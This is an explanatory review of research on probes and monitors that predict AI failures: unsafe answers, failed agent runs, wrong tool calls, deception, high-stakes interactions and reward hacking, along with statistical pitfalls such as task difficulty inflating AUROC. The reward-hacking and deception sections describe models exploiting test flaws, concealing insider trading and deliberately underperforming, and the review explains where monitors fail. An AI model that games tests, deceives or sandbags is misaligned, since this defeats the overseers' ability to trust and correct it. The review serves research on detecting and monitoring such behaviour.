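The partial answer "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high target if most continuations provide them. If the answer so far is only the word "The", the target is low when most continuations are harmless, even if the original answer turned out to be harmful. Labelling every token by the final outcome would train the monitor to flag ordinary openings like this one. StreamGuard learns to predict the average harmfulness of the continuations, so it doesn't have to generate any when it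 runs.

The largest version of StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers on time, stopped 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor trained to recognise the point where an answer becomes unsafe, stopped 89.9% on time. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of harmless answers worded like unsafe ones.

"On time" here means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, which is a looser standard than PREWARN's. An alarm raised before that sentence counts the same as one raised near its end. Kavumba and colleagues use this definition because their test set marks the unsafe sentence but not the exact token where the harm starts. In 91% of the answers, the first sentence was unsafe, so there was no earlier text in which to give a warning. The results show that training on forecasts makes the monitor slightly better, but not that its alarms come before the harm.

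### Judging an unfinished answer

Other monitors predict whether an unfinished answer will be correct. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) introduces Gnosis, a small add-on that reads a model's internal signals without changing the model. According to the paper, Gnosis can predict failures from partial reasoning, so software could stop a run likely to fail and avoid the remaining computation.

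The timing of these alarms is harder to judge than that of alarms for loops, because a wrong answer usually has no clear starting point. For mathematics problems, Obeso and colleagues used the highest score their hallucination probes gave anywhere in the solution. That score could fall on an early slip or on the wrong final answer, so someone would have to mark the first wrong step in each solution to find out whether an alarm came before the mistake.

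## Warnings raised before an agent acts

An agent's mistakes can take effect immediately, and some, such as deleting a file or sending a message, may be impossible to undo. But after the model writes a command, the software can hold it back until a monitor has scored the activations.

An alarm raised after the model writes a command but before the command runs may still come after the mistake. If the command is wrong, the model made the error when it wrote it, and the monitor is detecting an existing error rather than forecasting one. The alarm can still prevent the consequences. A forecast in the stricter sense concerns actions that the model has not yet written.

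### Labels for whole runs

Researchers often know only whether a run succeeded, so they label the early steps of a failed run "failure" even if the agent made its first mistake much later.

Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong is difficult even after the run has ended. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked language models to read transcripts of failed runs and name the earliest step that caused the failure. The highest accuracy was 52% on short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and 39% on longer ones, which averaged 29. Linear probes on small open models identified the step more often than the same models did in their written answers, but the probes used the complete transcript, so they explain failures after the run rather than forecast them.

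Nobody can calculate a warning's lead time unless the start of the failure is marked. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) partly solves this problem by dividing a failed run at the first critical error that the agent never corrects, treating the part before it as healthy and the rest as on course to fail.

### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop unpromising runs and save computation. Their agents were three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In each round of a run, the agent writes an action and the environment returns a result. In TextCraft, a text game, the agent has up to 20 rounds to make an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it has up to 10 rounds to find and buy a product that matches a request. The researchers collected 800 runs for each combination of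 model and environment and labelled each run by its final outcome.

After each of the first six actions, a separate logistic regression used the activation at the action's last token to predict whether the run would eventually fail. In TextCraft, the AUROC in the first round was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Forecasts for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop were near chance at first and became useful only after the second round.

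The researchers tested the probes on tasks left out of training. But their AUROCs pool runs from different tasks, so early forecasts may partly reflect how hard each task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this possibility by scoring probes within each task.

### How the cascade limits false alarms

The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues define "recall" as the share of successful runs that the monitor allows to finish, so 90% recall means a false-alarm rate of 10% per run. This rate is hard to control with six checks in a row because it depends on how much their false alarms overlap. If two checks each stop 2% of successful runs, together they stop 2% if they stop the same runs and 4% if they stop different ones.

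The researchers therefore chose the thresholds for all six checks together, in a system they call a cascade:

1. Each check gets a budget, which is the minimum share of successful runs it must let through. The options range from 85% to 100%, and 100% switches the check off.
2. On one fifth of the tasks, the researchers find the lowest threshold that meets each budget with 95% confidence. They use an exact formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If there are too few successful runs to support the budget, the check stops nothing.
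3. On another fifth of the tasks, they try all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations of budgets. They keep those whose recall exceeds the target by at least two percentage points, and choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the cascade stops no runs.
4. They test the chosen cascade on the remaining tasks.

The whole procedure ran 20 times with different random splits. The table gives the average share of generated tokens saved:

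| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% recall | Best single check, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 22% | 17% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 30% | 27% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 36% | 19% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 3% | 14% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 8% | 42% |

For comparison, stopping a random 10% of runs after the first round would also spare 90% of the successful ones and save slightly less than 10% of the tokens. The cascade does much better in all six settings. Its advantage over a single check is largest in WebShop with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, where first-round forecasts are weak. The cascade can combine early checks, which can save more tokens, with later ones, which forecast better.

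A third environment, ALFWorld, in which agents carry out household tasks described in text, was harder. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a 95% target, the cascade kept 94% of successful runs and saved 11% of the tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in only 22% of attempts, and a 90% target, it kept 96% of successful runs and saved 4% of the tokens, about as well as random stopping would have done. Ruan and colleagues present this as the intended behaviour when the evidence is weak, since the cascade sacrificed few successes.

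On average, recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all TextCraft and WebShop settings, but individual splits varied more. In a separate batch of 20 splits for TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, four fell below a 90% target. A formal guarantee requires a final test on fresh runs. If the true recall is ρ, the chance that all n successful runs in the sample survive is ρⁿ. The highest recall that the sample can certify with 95% confidence is therefore

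0.05^(1/n).

With 114 successful runs, this is 97.4%. Certifying 98% takes 149 successes and certifying 99% takes 299, however good the probe is.

Ruan and colleagues calculated the token savings from recorded runs and did not measure time or money saved by a live system.

### Forecasts from what the agent does

Ruan and colleagues also tried a monitor that used only a few simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as the average probability of its tokens, the length of the run so far and the number of error messages. In the first round, it was barely better than chance. At 95% recall, it saved 10% of the tokens in WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B and 25% in TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, while the probe saved 42% in both cases. Adding these features to the probe did not improve it.

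This monitor did not read the text of the agent's actions, though that text can help predict failure early. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of agents that receive unreliable search results, a logistic regression predicted later failure from features of the first tool call, including how many words the question shared with the search query and with the returned page.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the visible record more thoroughly. It turns each step, including the tool, its arguments and its result, into weighted word counts and assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event types learned from the data. A small recurrent network then updates its risk estimate after every step. A separate network is trained for each value of H to predict whether the run will end in failure within the next H steps. If H is infinite, the network predicts whether the run will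 eventually fail.

Like De Negri and colleagues, Huang and colleagues set the threshold with a false-alarm budget, here 10% of successful runs. They tested the monitor on recorded runs from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failures detected, H = 3 | Run remaining, H = 3 | Failures detected, any distance | Run remaining, any distance | False alarms, any distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% | 9% |
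| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% | 10% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% | 11% |

"Run remaining" is the average share of a failed run left at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero. It measures the time to the end of the run, not to the mistake. On τ²-Bench, the H = 3 monitor detected nearly every failure, but typically with only a few steps left, and the decisive error may have happened much earlier. A simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left on average.

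The results do not show whether activations are better than visible text. Every task in the PrefixGuard test set also appears in its training data, so the monitor may have learned which tasks tend to fail. Ruan and colleagues used different benchmarks and kept training and test tasks apart. Reading the text also does not guarantee a good forecast. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, judged partial runs without special training and was close to chance on two of the four benchmarks.

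Monitors trained on final outcomes also aren't trained to flag runs that succeed but break rules, because those runs count as healthy during training. Huang and colleagues checked 265 customer-service runs that the benchmark counted as successes and found that 21 had broken at least one of five rules, for instance by trying to change an order whose status no longer allowed it.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that measures of a model's uncertainty partway through a long run are of limited use for predicting failure. One reason is that agents switch approaches, so low confidence in an abandoned plan is weak evidence about the final result.

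### Wrong and invented tool calls

A monitor that checks one tool call at a time doesn't need labels for whole runs, because each call can be labelled right or wrong by itself. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to detect when a model chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong arguments, or made up a result instead of calling it. These classifiers combine activations from the tool's name, the arguments and the closing bracket, so they can classify a call only once the model has finished writing it. The software can then block the call, repair it or ask the user.

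The classifier's accuracy was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Qwen7B. Asking the model for the same call three times and checking whether the answers agreed reached 94% to 95% accuracy, but required several times as much computation. The repeated-sampling results imply that roughly a quarter of the calls by GPT-OSS-20B and Llama were wrong, and about a tenth of those by Qwen. If both methods were tested on the same calls, approving every call would have been right about 76% of the time for Llama and 89% for Qwen, more often than the classifier was.

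In a larger study, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave each of 18 models 750 requests and trained linear probes to detect errors from the activation at the last token of the completed call. The AUROC was above 0.80 for most models and averaged about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected other kinds, often with an AUROC above 0.75.

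The false-alarm rates were high. At a threshold that caught 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls by the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% of those by the smaller models. The 70-billion-parameter models got roughly 10% of their calls wrong, so only about 23% of the alarms for those models would flag wrong calls. At these false-alarm rates, an agent that made 20 correct calls in a row would almost certainly trigger at least one false alarm.

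A probe's usefulness also depends on the kind of error. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had unusually high AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, but that model got nearly half of its calls wrong, mostly by supplying the wrong type of data. An ordinary program can catch such errors without reading activations. Probes are more useful for catching plausible but incorrect values, such as a wrong date in the right format.

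*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a related linear probe that runs before the tool call and estimates whether the task requires a tool. The software then starts the model's response based on that estimate. This gave a better balance between accuracy and computation than prompting the model to decide for itself.

### Deception and high-stakes situations

Probes for unsafe behaviour are often trained on labels that don't describe a future action. The best-known example is a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and retest in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training examples are simple factual statements, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The response text is the same in both cases, and the probe learns to detect from the model's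 activations which instruction the model was given. The last five tokens are left out so that the probe cannot rely on whether the completed statement is true.

A positive label means that the model was prompted to deceive. In the original tests, the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs above 0.96, including cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. In the retest by Natarajan and colleagues, the probe averages its scores over nearly the whole response, so it classifies text the model has already written and does not predict whether an agent is about to deceive someone.

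The retest used the model Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUROC was only 0.69. The highest score was 0.98, on a game in which the model was told to lie, and the lowest was 0.37, worse than chance, on questions where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. The wording of the two training instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance between probes. Even when the researchers picked the best wording for each set after seeing the results, the average rose only to 0.80. Earlier work they cite found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that many supposed deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies, which is a different task because a person can deceive with true statements.

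McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to recognise situations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled both the training examples and the test conversations. A positive label means that the stakes are high, whether or not the model does anything wrong. Such a probe can flag an action for closer checking before an agent takes it, but the flag does not predict that the action will be bad.

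The probe read activations from Llama 3.3 70B and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on test sets that differed considerably from its training data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct. Single words could mislead the probe. For example, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

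McKenzie and colleagues recommend using the probe as a first filter because it needs about a millionth of the computation of a language model. In their system, the probe scores every conversation and sends only the uncertain ones to a monitor that needs more computation. For most of the language models they tried, this combination was more accurate than either monitor alone.

AI companies have taken a similar approach. McKenzie and colleagues cite 2025 research from Anthropic on using a model's own activations as a low-compute first stage for detecting harmful content and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These monitors, like Google's probes in Gemini, classify the content of a conversation. Gao's monitor comes closer to forecasting an unsafe action because it predicts whether an agent will follow a planted instruction.

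### Reward hacking in written code

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A coding agent might return an object that counts as equal to every correct answer, and so pass the tests without solving the problem. The model often works out such a trick in its reasoning before it submits any code, which leaves time to intervene.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor for GPT-OSS-20B while the model still almost never cheated by exploiting the tests. Another language model wrote examples of using an exploit, considering one but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly. The researchers fed these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network on the resulting activations. At each point in a text, the network compresses the activations up to then into a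 short vector. It learns to predict how this vector will change and to recognise passages where the writer adopts an exploit.

They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the model that had learned to cheat through further training. The monitor distinguished hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. Set to flag any response with at least 20 high-scoring tokens, it caught every hacked response among 553 and raised 14 false alarms, though ten of those 14 responses contained reasoning about an exploit. In one, the model had decided to cheat but stopped before submitting an answer.

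This is mainly failure detection, because the training labels mark passages where the model has already adopted the exploit. In a version of the network trained without behaviour labels, however, the average vector shifted towards patterns associated with hacking before the first token marked as hacking. Like the averaged brain recordings before human errors, this average does not show how often an alarm based on the shift would be false.

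The researchers also used the monitor to change what the model wrote, by adjusting its activations during writing to lower the hacking score. This reduced hacking from 37.5% of responses to none and preserved all the honest solutions that had passed before, but more responses ended without an answer.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) used a much broader label. The researchers trained two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Their classifier was trained to identify which version had produced each token, so even harmless tokens from the second version were labelled as hacking. Llama's scores were high early in the reasoning and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. An early high score may therefore only identify the model version, and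 a rule based on when scores rise in one model would not suit the other.

### Robots

Failures of robots are easier to time, because an observer can see when an object falls. *SAFE* (2025) tests failure prediction on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A small network g reads the model's last-layer activation e at each step, and the failure score adds up its outputs:

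s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Each label covers a whole run. The score can only rise, so a fixed threshold would eventually flag any long run. The alarm threshold at each step is instead based on the scores of successful runs at that step. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, the method can limit the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm to a chosen level. That guarantee doesn't strictly extend to new tasks, because the threshold comes from familiar ones.

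Across four simulated settings, the network's average AUROC was 0.81 on tasks that appeared in training and 0.78 on new tasks, where the best alternative method reached 0.74. A version of the network whose score could fall as well as rise reached 0.77, so the result isn't explained only by using a score that can't fall.

The researchers also marked the moment in each failed run when a person would say the robot had failed or needed help. They report that the monitor could detect failures early in a run, potentially before that moment, but their individual examples mostly show detection afterwards. In two failed runs on a real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

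## Whether a probe reads the task or the attempt

Most AUROCs in the previous sections are pooled over many tasks, so they may largely reflect which tasks are hard. Forecasts made before the first token can only reflect the task. Forecasts made during a run could also contain information about the attempt, but a pooled AUROC cannot show whether they do.

### Same-task and cross-task pairs

Some of the pairs of failed and successful runs behind a pooled AUROC come from the same task and the rest from different tasks, so the pooled figure is a weighted average:

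pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task.

Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Take a predictor that ignores the run and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs:

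| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which run scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | The failure |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | The success |
| Same task | Same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | Tie, counts half |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score.

Same-task pairs make up 18% of the total here, but their share shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks, because the number of cross-task pairs rises with the square of the number of tasks. For ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks by Laguna-XS.2, an open model, the share is about 0.07%. Suppose two monitors do equally well on cross-task pairs, but one separates failed from successful runs of the same task perfectly and the other does no better than chance. Their pooled AUROCs would differ by only about 0.0003. A real signal about the run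 would normally improve the cross-task comparisons too, but so would a better estimate of task difficulty, so a higher pooled AUROC could come from either.

Bulut (2026) derives the same formula for language models solving mathematics problems in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and adds that many studies collect only one attempt per problem. With one attempt per problem, w is zero, and even a high pooled AUROC cannot show that a probe has detected anything about the attempt.

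### How far difficulty alone can go

Difficulty alone can produce AUROCs as high as those in the literature. Bulut took 192,315 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. He scored each answer by how often the model's other answers to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other answer, so the score recorded whether that one was right. This crude score uses neither the question nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917.

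Bulut reports that published probes of reasoning have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports 0.79 from the first reasoning step and up to 0.95 for a linear probe. According to Bulut, that paper's within-problem analysis covers only probes of the complete reasoning, not the first-step result. Because these ranges overlap, the published AUROCs are no evidence against the probes detecting difficulty. The overlap doesn't prove that they do, since the models and problems differ.

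EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found the same in agents. In 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor based only on how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A monitor that used the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.686 when pooled across tasks and 0.543 among attempts at the same task.

Such a predictor needs earlier attempts at the same task, which a new task doesn't have. A predictor given only the task's description and software project scored much lower, at 0.598. But on LiveClawBench, a collection of assistant tasks, a predictor given only the benchmark's difficulty rating and subject label scored 0.826. Monitors of the runs scored 0.73 to 0.75 on that benchmark, but only 0.50 to 0.54 when comparing attempts at the same task.

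### Coding-agent probes scored within tasks

These monitors used the visible record of the run, and activations might contain a signal that the text doesn't. To test this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used runs that Silva, Tu and Monperrus had collected for a different purpose in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026). Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an agent's program would pass its tests. The probes reached an AUROC as high as 0.83 for the current program and predicted the results of later edits better than chance about 25 steps ahead.

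Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. This control shows that the probes had not simply memorised noise, but it doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation, because shuffling labels across all runs also breaks the link between labels and tasks. On one benchmark, the AUROC levelled off at about 0.60 for predictions up to 50 steps ahead. A probe that partly recognised difficulty would produce this plateau, since a task's difficulty doesn't change during a run.

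EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained new linear probes to predict each run's final outcome. They took activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, at four of the model's 40 layers, and put all runs of a task in either the training set or the test set. The within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one combination of layer and turn was reliably above chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen.

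The method could have found a strong signal. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the researchers gave it an input that encoded the outcome, and close to 0.5 when they gave it random noise. Probes on the same activations could also identify the software project almost perfectly and estimate the length of the run closely. The activations contained plenty of information that a linear probe could extract, but very little about which attempts at a task would fail.

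A weak signal could still have escaped detection. For Laguna, the within-task AUROC had a standard error of 0.0193. The smallest effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting was therefore

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554,

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. An average within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more is unlikely, but 0.53 is quite possible. The result also covers only linear probes, the first ten turns, and tasks with both outcomes. The researchers left out Laguna's runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory.

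Choosing a monitor by pooled AUROC can favor a predictor that does no better than chance within a task. A predictor that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best probe at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50.

The same doubt applies to the probes that Ruan and colleagues used to stop agents early. But their agents were much smaller models, and EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that weaker agents' failures are easier to predict within tasks. The probes may therefore have detected something about the run.

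### A probe of the first four tokens

In 2025, Joey David reported that a probe could predict, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut tested this claim. David had only one attempt per problem, so it was impossible to check whether the probe could distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

Bulut rebuilt the probe using public data with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 mathematics problems. He recovered the activations by feeding the saved text through a compressed copy of the model. The pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, very close to David's figure. He then scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. This AUROC did not differ reliably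 from chance at any of ten positions up to token 512.

Different attempts at a problem have barely diverged after four tokens, so a strong signal about the attempt would have been surprising. The results at later positions are more informative because by token 512 the model has written several paragraphs.

In a separate experiment, Bulut tested whether adding early signals to a question-only baseline improved its predictions. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, simple features of its text and which of two small models was answering. The early signals were 15 summaries of the model's uncertainty and activations over the first 512 tokens. On problems left out of training, adding them raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test included only 17 problems, and the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so this test alone cannot rule out a useful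 gain.

### Failures that show up in the attempt

Bulut also looked for information about the attempt by subtracting each problem's average activation from the activations of all attempts at that problem. This removes everything that is constant for a problem, including its difficulty. A probe trained on the remainder was still at chance after four tokens, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.556 after 32 tokens and 0.52 to 0.54 later.

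He also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. For three of them, the AUROC after four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. With shuffled labels, the best of the 22 probes reached at most 0.76, so chance is unlikely to explain these results, at least the higher ones. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, wrong answers were a sixth to a quarter as long as right ones, because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. The probes had almost no predictive power on problems where failure was common.

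*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. In 73 pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, the probe gave the right attempt the better score 74% of the time. Using the model's token probabilities and facts about the puzzle instead gave 52%.

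This is good evidence of a signal about the attempt, but the signal also seems to be visible in the text. A classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt reached its answer first, but only 52% of the time, no better than chance, when it didn't. The wrong attempts that finished first, like Bulut's short failures, may be cases where the model answers too quickly. Kirin's tests on school mathematics problems and on a second version of the model were inconclusive.

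Signals about the run also get stronger as it goes on. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 coding runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so short runs dropping out didn't affect the comparison. For a monitor that read the visible record, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Some of this increase may come from detecting failures that have already happened, since more runs have gone wrong by turn ten.

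The signal can be considerably stronger once the output is complete. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared passing and failing programs for the same problem. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. The probes' within-problem AUROCs ranged from about 0.67 to 0.84. The highest came from only 19 problems, and the researchers chose each probe's layer on the same data they used to score it, which probably inflates the figures somewhat. The models' own confidence worked about as well as the probes. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model, confidence had an AUROC of 0.703 and the probe had one of 0.677.

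Probing a model at its intermediate answers falls between forecasting an error and checking a final answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided long chains of reasoning into passages that each reached an answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was right. The AUROC was above 0.7 on every dataset and above 0.9 for one model on competition mathematics. On another set of mathematics problems, the probes' accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a passage and was 14% lower a tenth of the way through it.

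A model may reach both right and wrong answers in one attempt, so these data allow comparisons within the same problem. But Zhang and colleagues pooled the passages from all problems, and Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem test would account for much of the reported performance. Also, by the end of a passage, the model has already written the answer that the probe is used to check. The result therefore supports using probes to check intermediate answers more than using them to predict mistakes in advance.

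### Training on failed and successful runs of the same task

A monitor trained on final outcomes has every reason to learn difficulty, because difficulty predicts most of the labels. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, changed the training to counteract this. Their monitor is a small language model that reads a coding agent's task description and its last eight steps. It does not use the agent's activations. In addition to the usual labels, the researchers trained it on pairs of partial runs from the same task, at a similar stage, where one run later succeeded and the other failed. The penalty for each pair was

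−log σ(s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the predicted success score of the run that succeeded and s₋ that of the run that failed. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends only on the task and a part that depends on the run. The task part is the same in both scores and cancels out, so only the run part can reduce the penalty.

The monitor also raised no alarms during the first 20 of up to 100 steps, when signals about the run tend to be weakest. The table gives the share of failing runs it caught on 100 tasks left out of training, with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent:

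| False-alarm budget | Full monitor | Without the recent steps | Without the task description | Number of steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 29.9% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 56.3% | 65.3% | 50.9% |

Removing the recent steps lowered the detection rate by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the monitor used information from the run. But it could make about three quarters of its detections at the 5% budget without that information. For a smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the recent steps made almost no difference at a 5% budget (39.8% with them, 39.0% without), though they helped at 10% (55.2% with them, 46.7% without). Wang and colleagues do not report a within-task AUROC, so the effect of training on pairs is uncertain. Researchers could train an activation probe with the same penalty.

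### Choosing a task or stopping a run

A forecast of difficulty is enough for decisions about the whole task, such as which model should attempt it, so a within-task AUROC of 0.5 is not a problem for a router.

Deciding whether to stop a run requires different information. In the example of the two software tasks, a monitor that used only difficulty would stop all ten runs of the hard task, including the one that was going to succeed, and let all ten runs of the easy task continue, including the one that was going to fail. Restarting a stopped run would be pointless, because the new run would trigger the same alarm. If the developer only wants to avoid using computation on hard tasks, it would be better not to start them. In simulations by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early was worthwhile only at within-task AUROCs of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above what the early monitors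 achieved.

Even a good forecast that a run will fail leaves open what to do about it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated wrong answers to mathematics problems into three groups by restarting the model from many points in its reasoning and counting how often it still reached the right answer:

- The problem was beyond the model, which had almost no chance of success even from the start. A stronger model is needed.
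- The model still had a reasonable chance at every point tested. Another attempt may well succeed.
- The model had a reasonable chance until one particular step, after which it almost never recovered. The software could return to the point before that step.

More than half of the wrong answers were to problems beyond the model, where a forecast of difficulty would be enough, but forecasts about the particular attempt matter for the rest. A probe trained on final outcomes had an AUROC of 0.81 at the end of the reasoning, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier based on features of the text. For the larger of two models, with a threshold of 0.5, the probe missed 47% of the failures that another attempt could have fixed and 81% of those caused by a single step. It missed about as many failures on problems beyond the model, so it was not simply detecting difficult problems. None of the individual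 probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the decisive step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning.

### Controls for future studies

The most important control is to collect several attempts at each task by the same model and report the within-task AUROC next to the pooled one. Only tasks with both outcomes contribute to it. If a model succeeds at a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is

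1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

If a model solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. A study of a strong model therefore needs many attempts per task. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task are not independent.

When only one attempt per task is available, researchers can test whether the probe predicts errors better than a baseline that uses only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of why this matters. If a test set combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict errors from the mention of 2025 alone. According to the paper, studies of probes usually omit the question-only baseline.

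The baseline has to be strong. In Kirin's second set of logic puzzles, the probe appeared to add 0.153 to the AUROC when the baseline contained only the model's token probabilities. When the baseline included six facts about each puzzle, the gain was 0.053 and no longer clearly different from zero. Bulut suggests that a probe of the activations before the first token would be an even stronger baseline than features of the question's text. Combining the baseline with the probe also requires care. In earlier versions of Kirin's analysis, compressing 24,576 activation values together with a handful of simple features almost eliminated the simple features, so the combined predictor behaved as if they weren't there.

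Shuffling labels within each task makes them a better control because it preserves the task's failure rate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for a different confound, an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, trained a second probe on them, and subtracted its AUROC from the real probe's. The difference averaged 0.26 to 0.28, so position did not explain the result. The same comparison with labels shuffled within tasks would show how much of a probe's AUROC comes from task difficulty.

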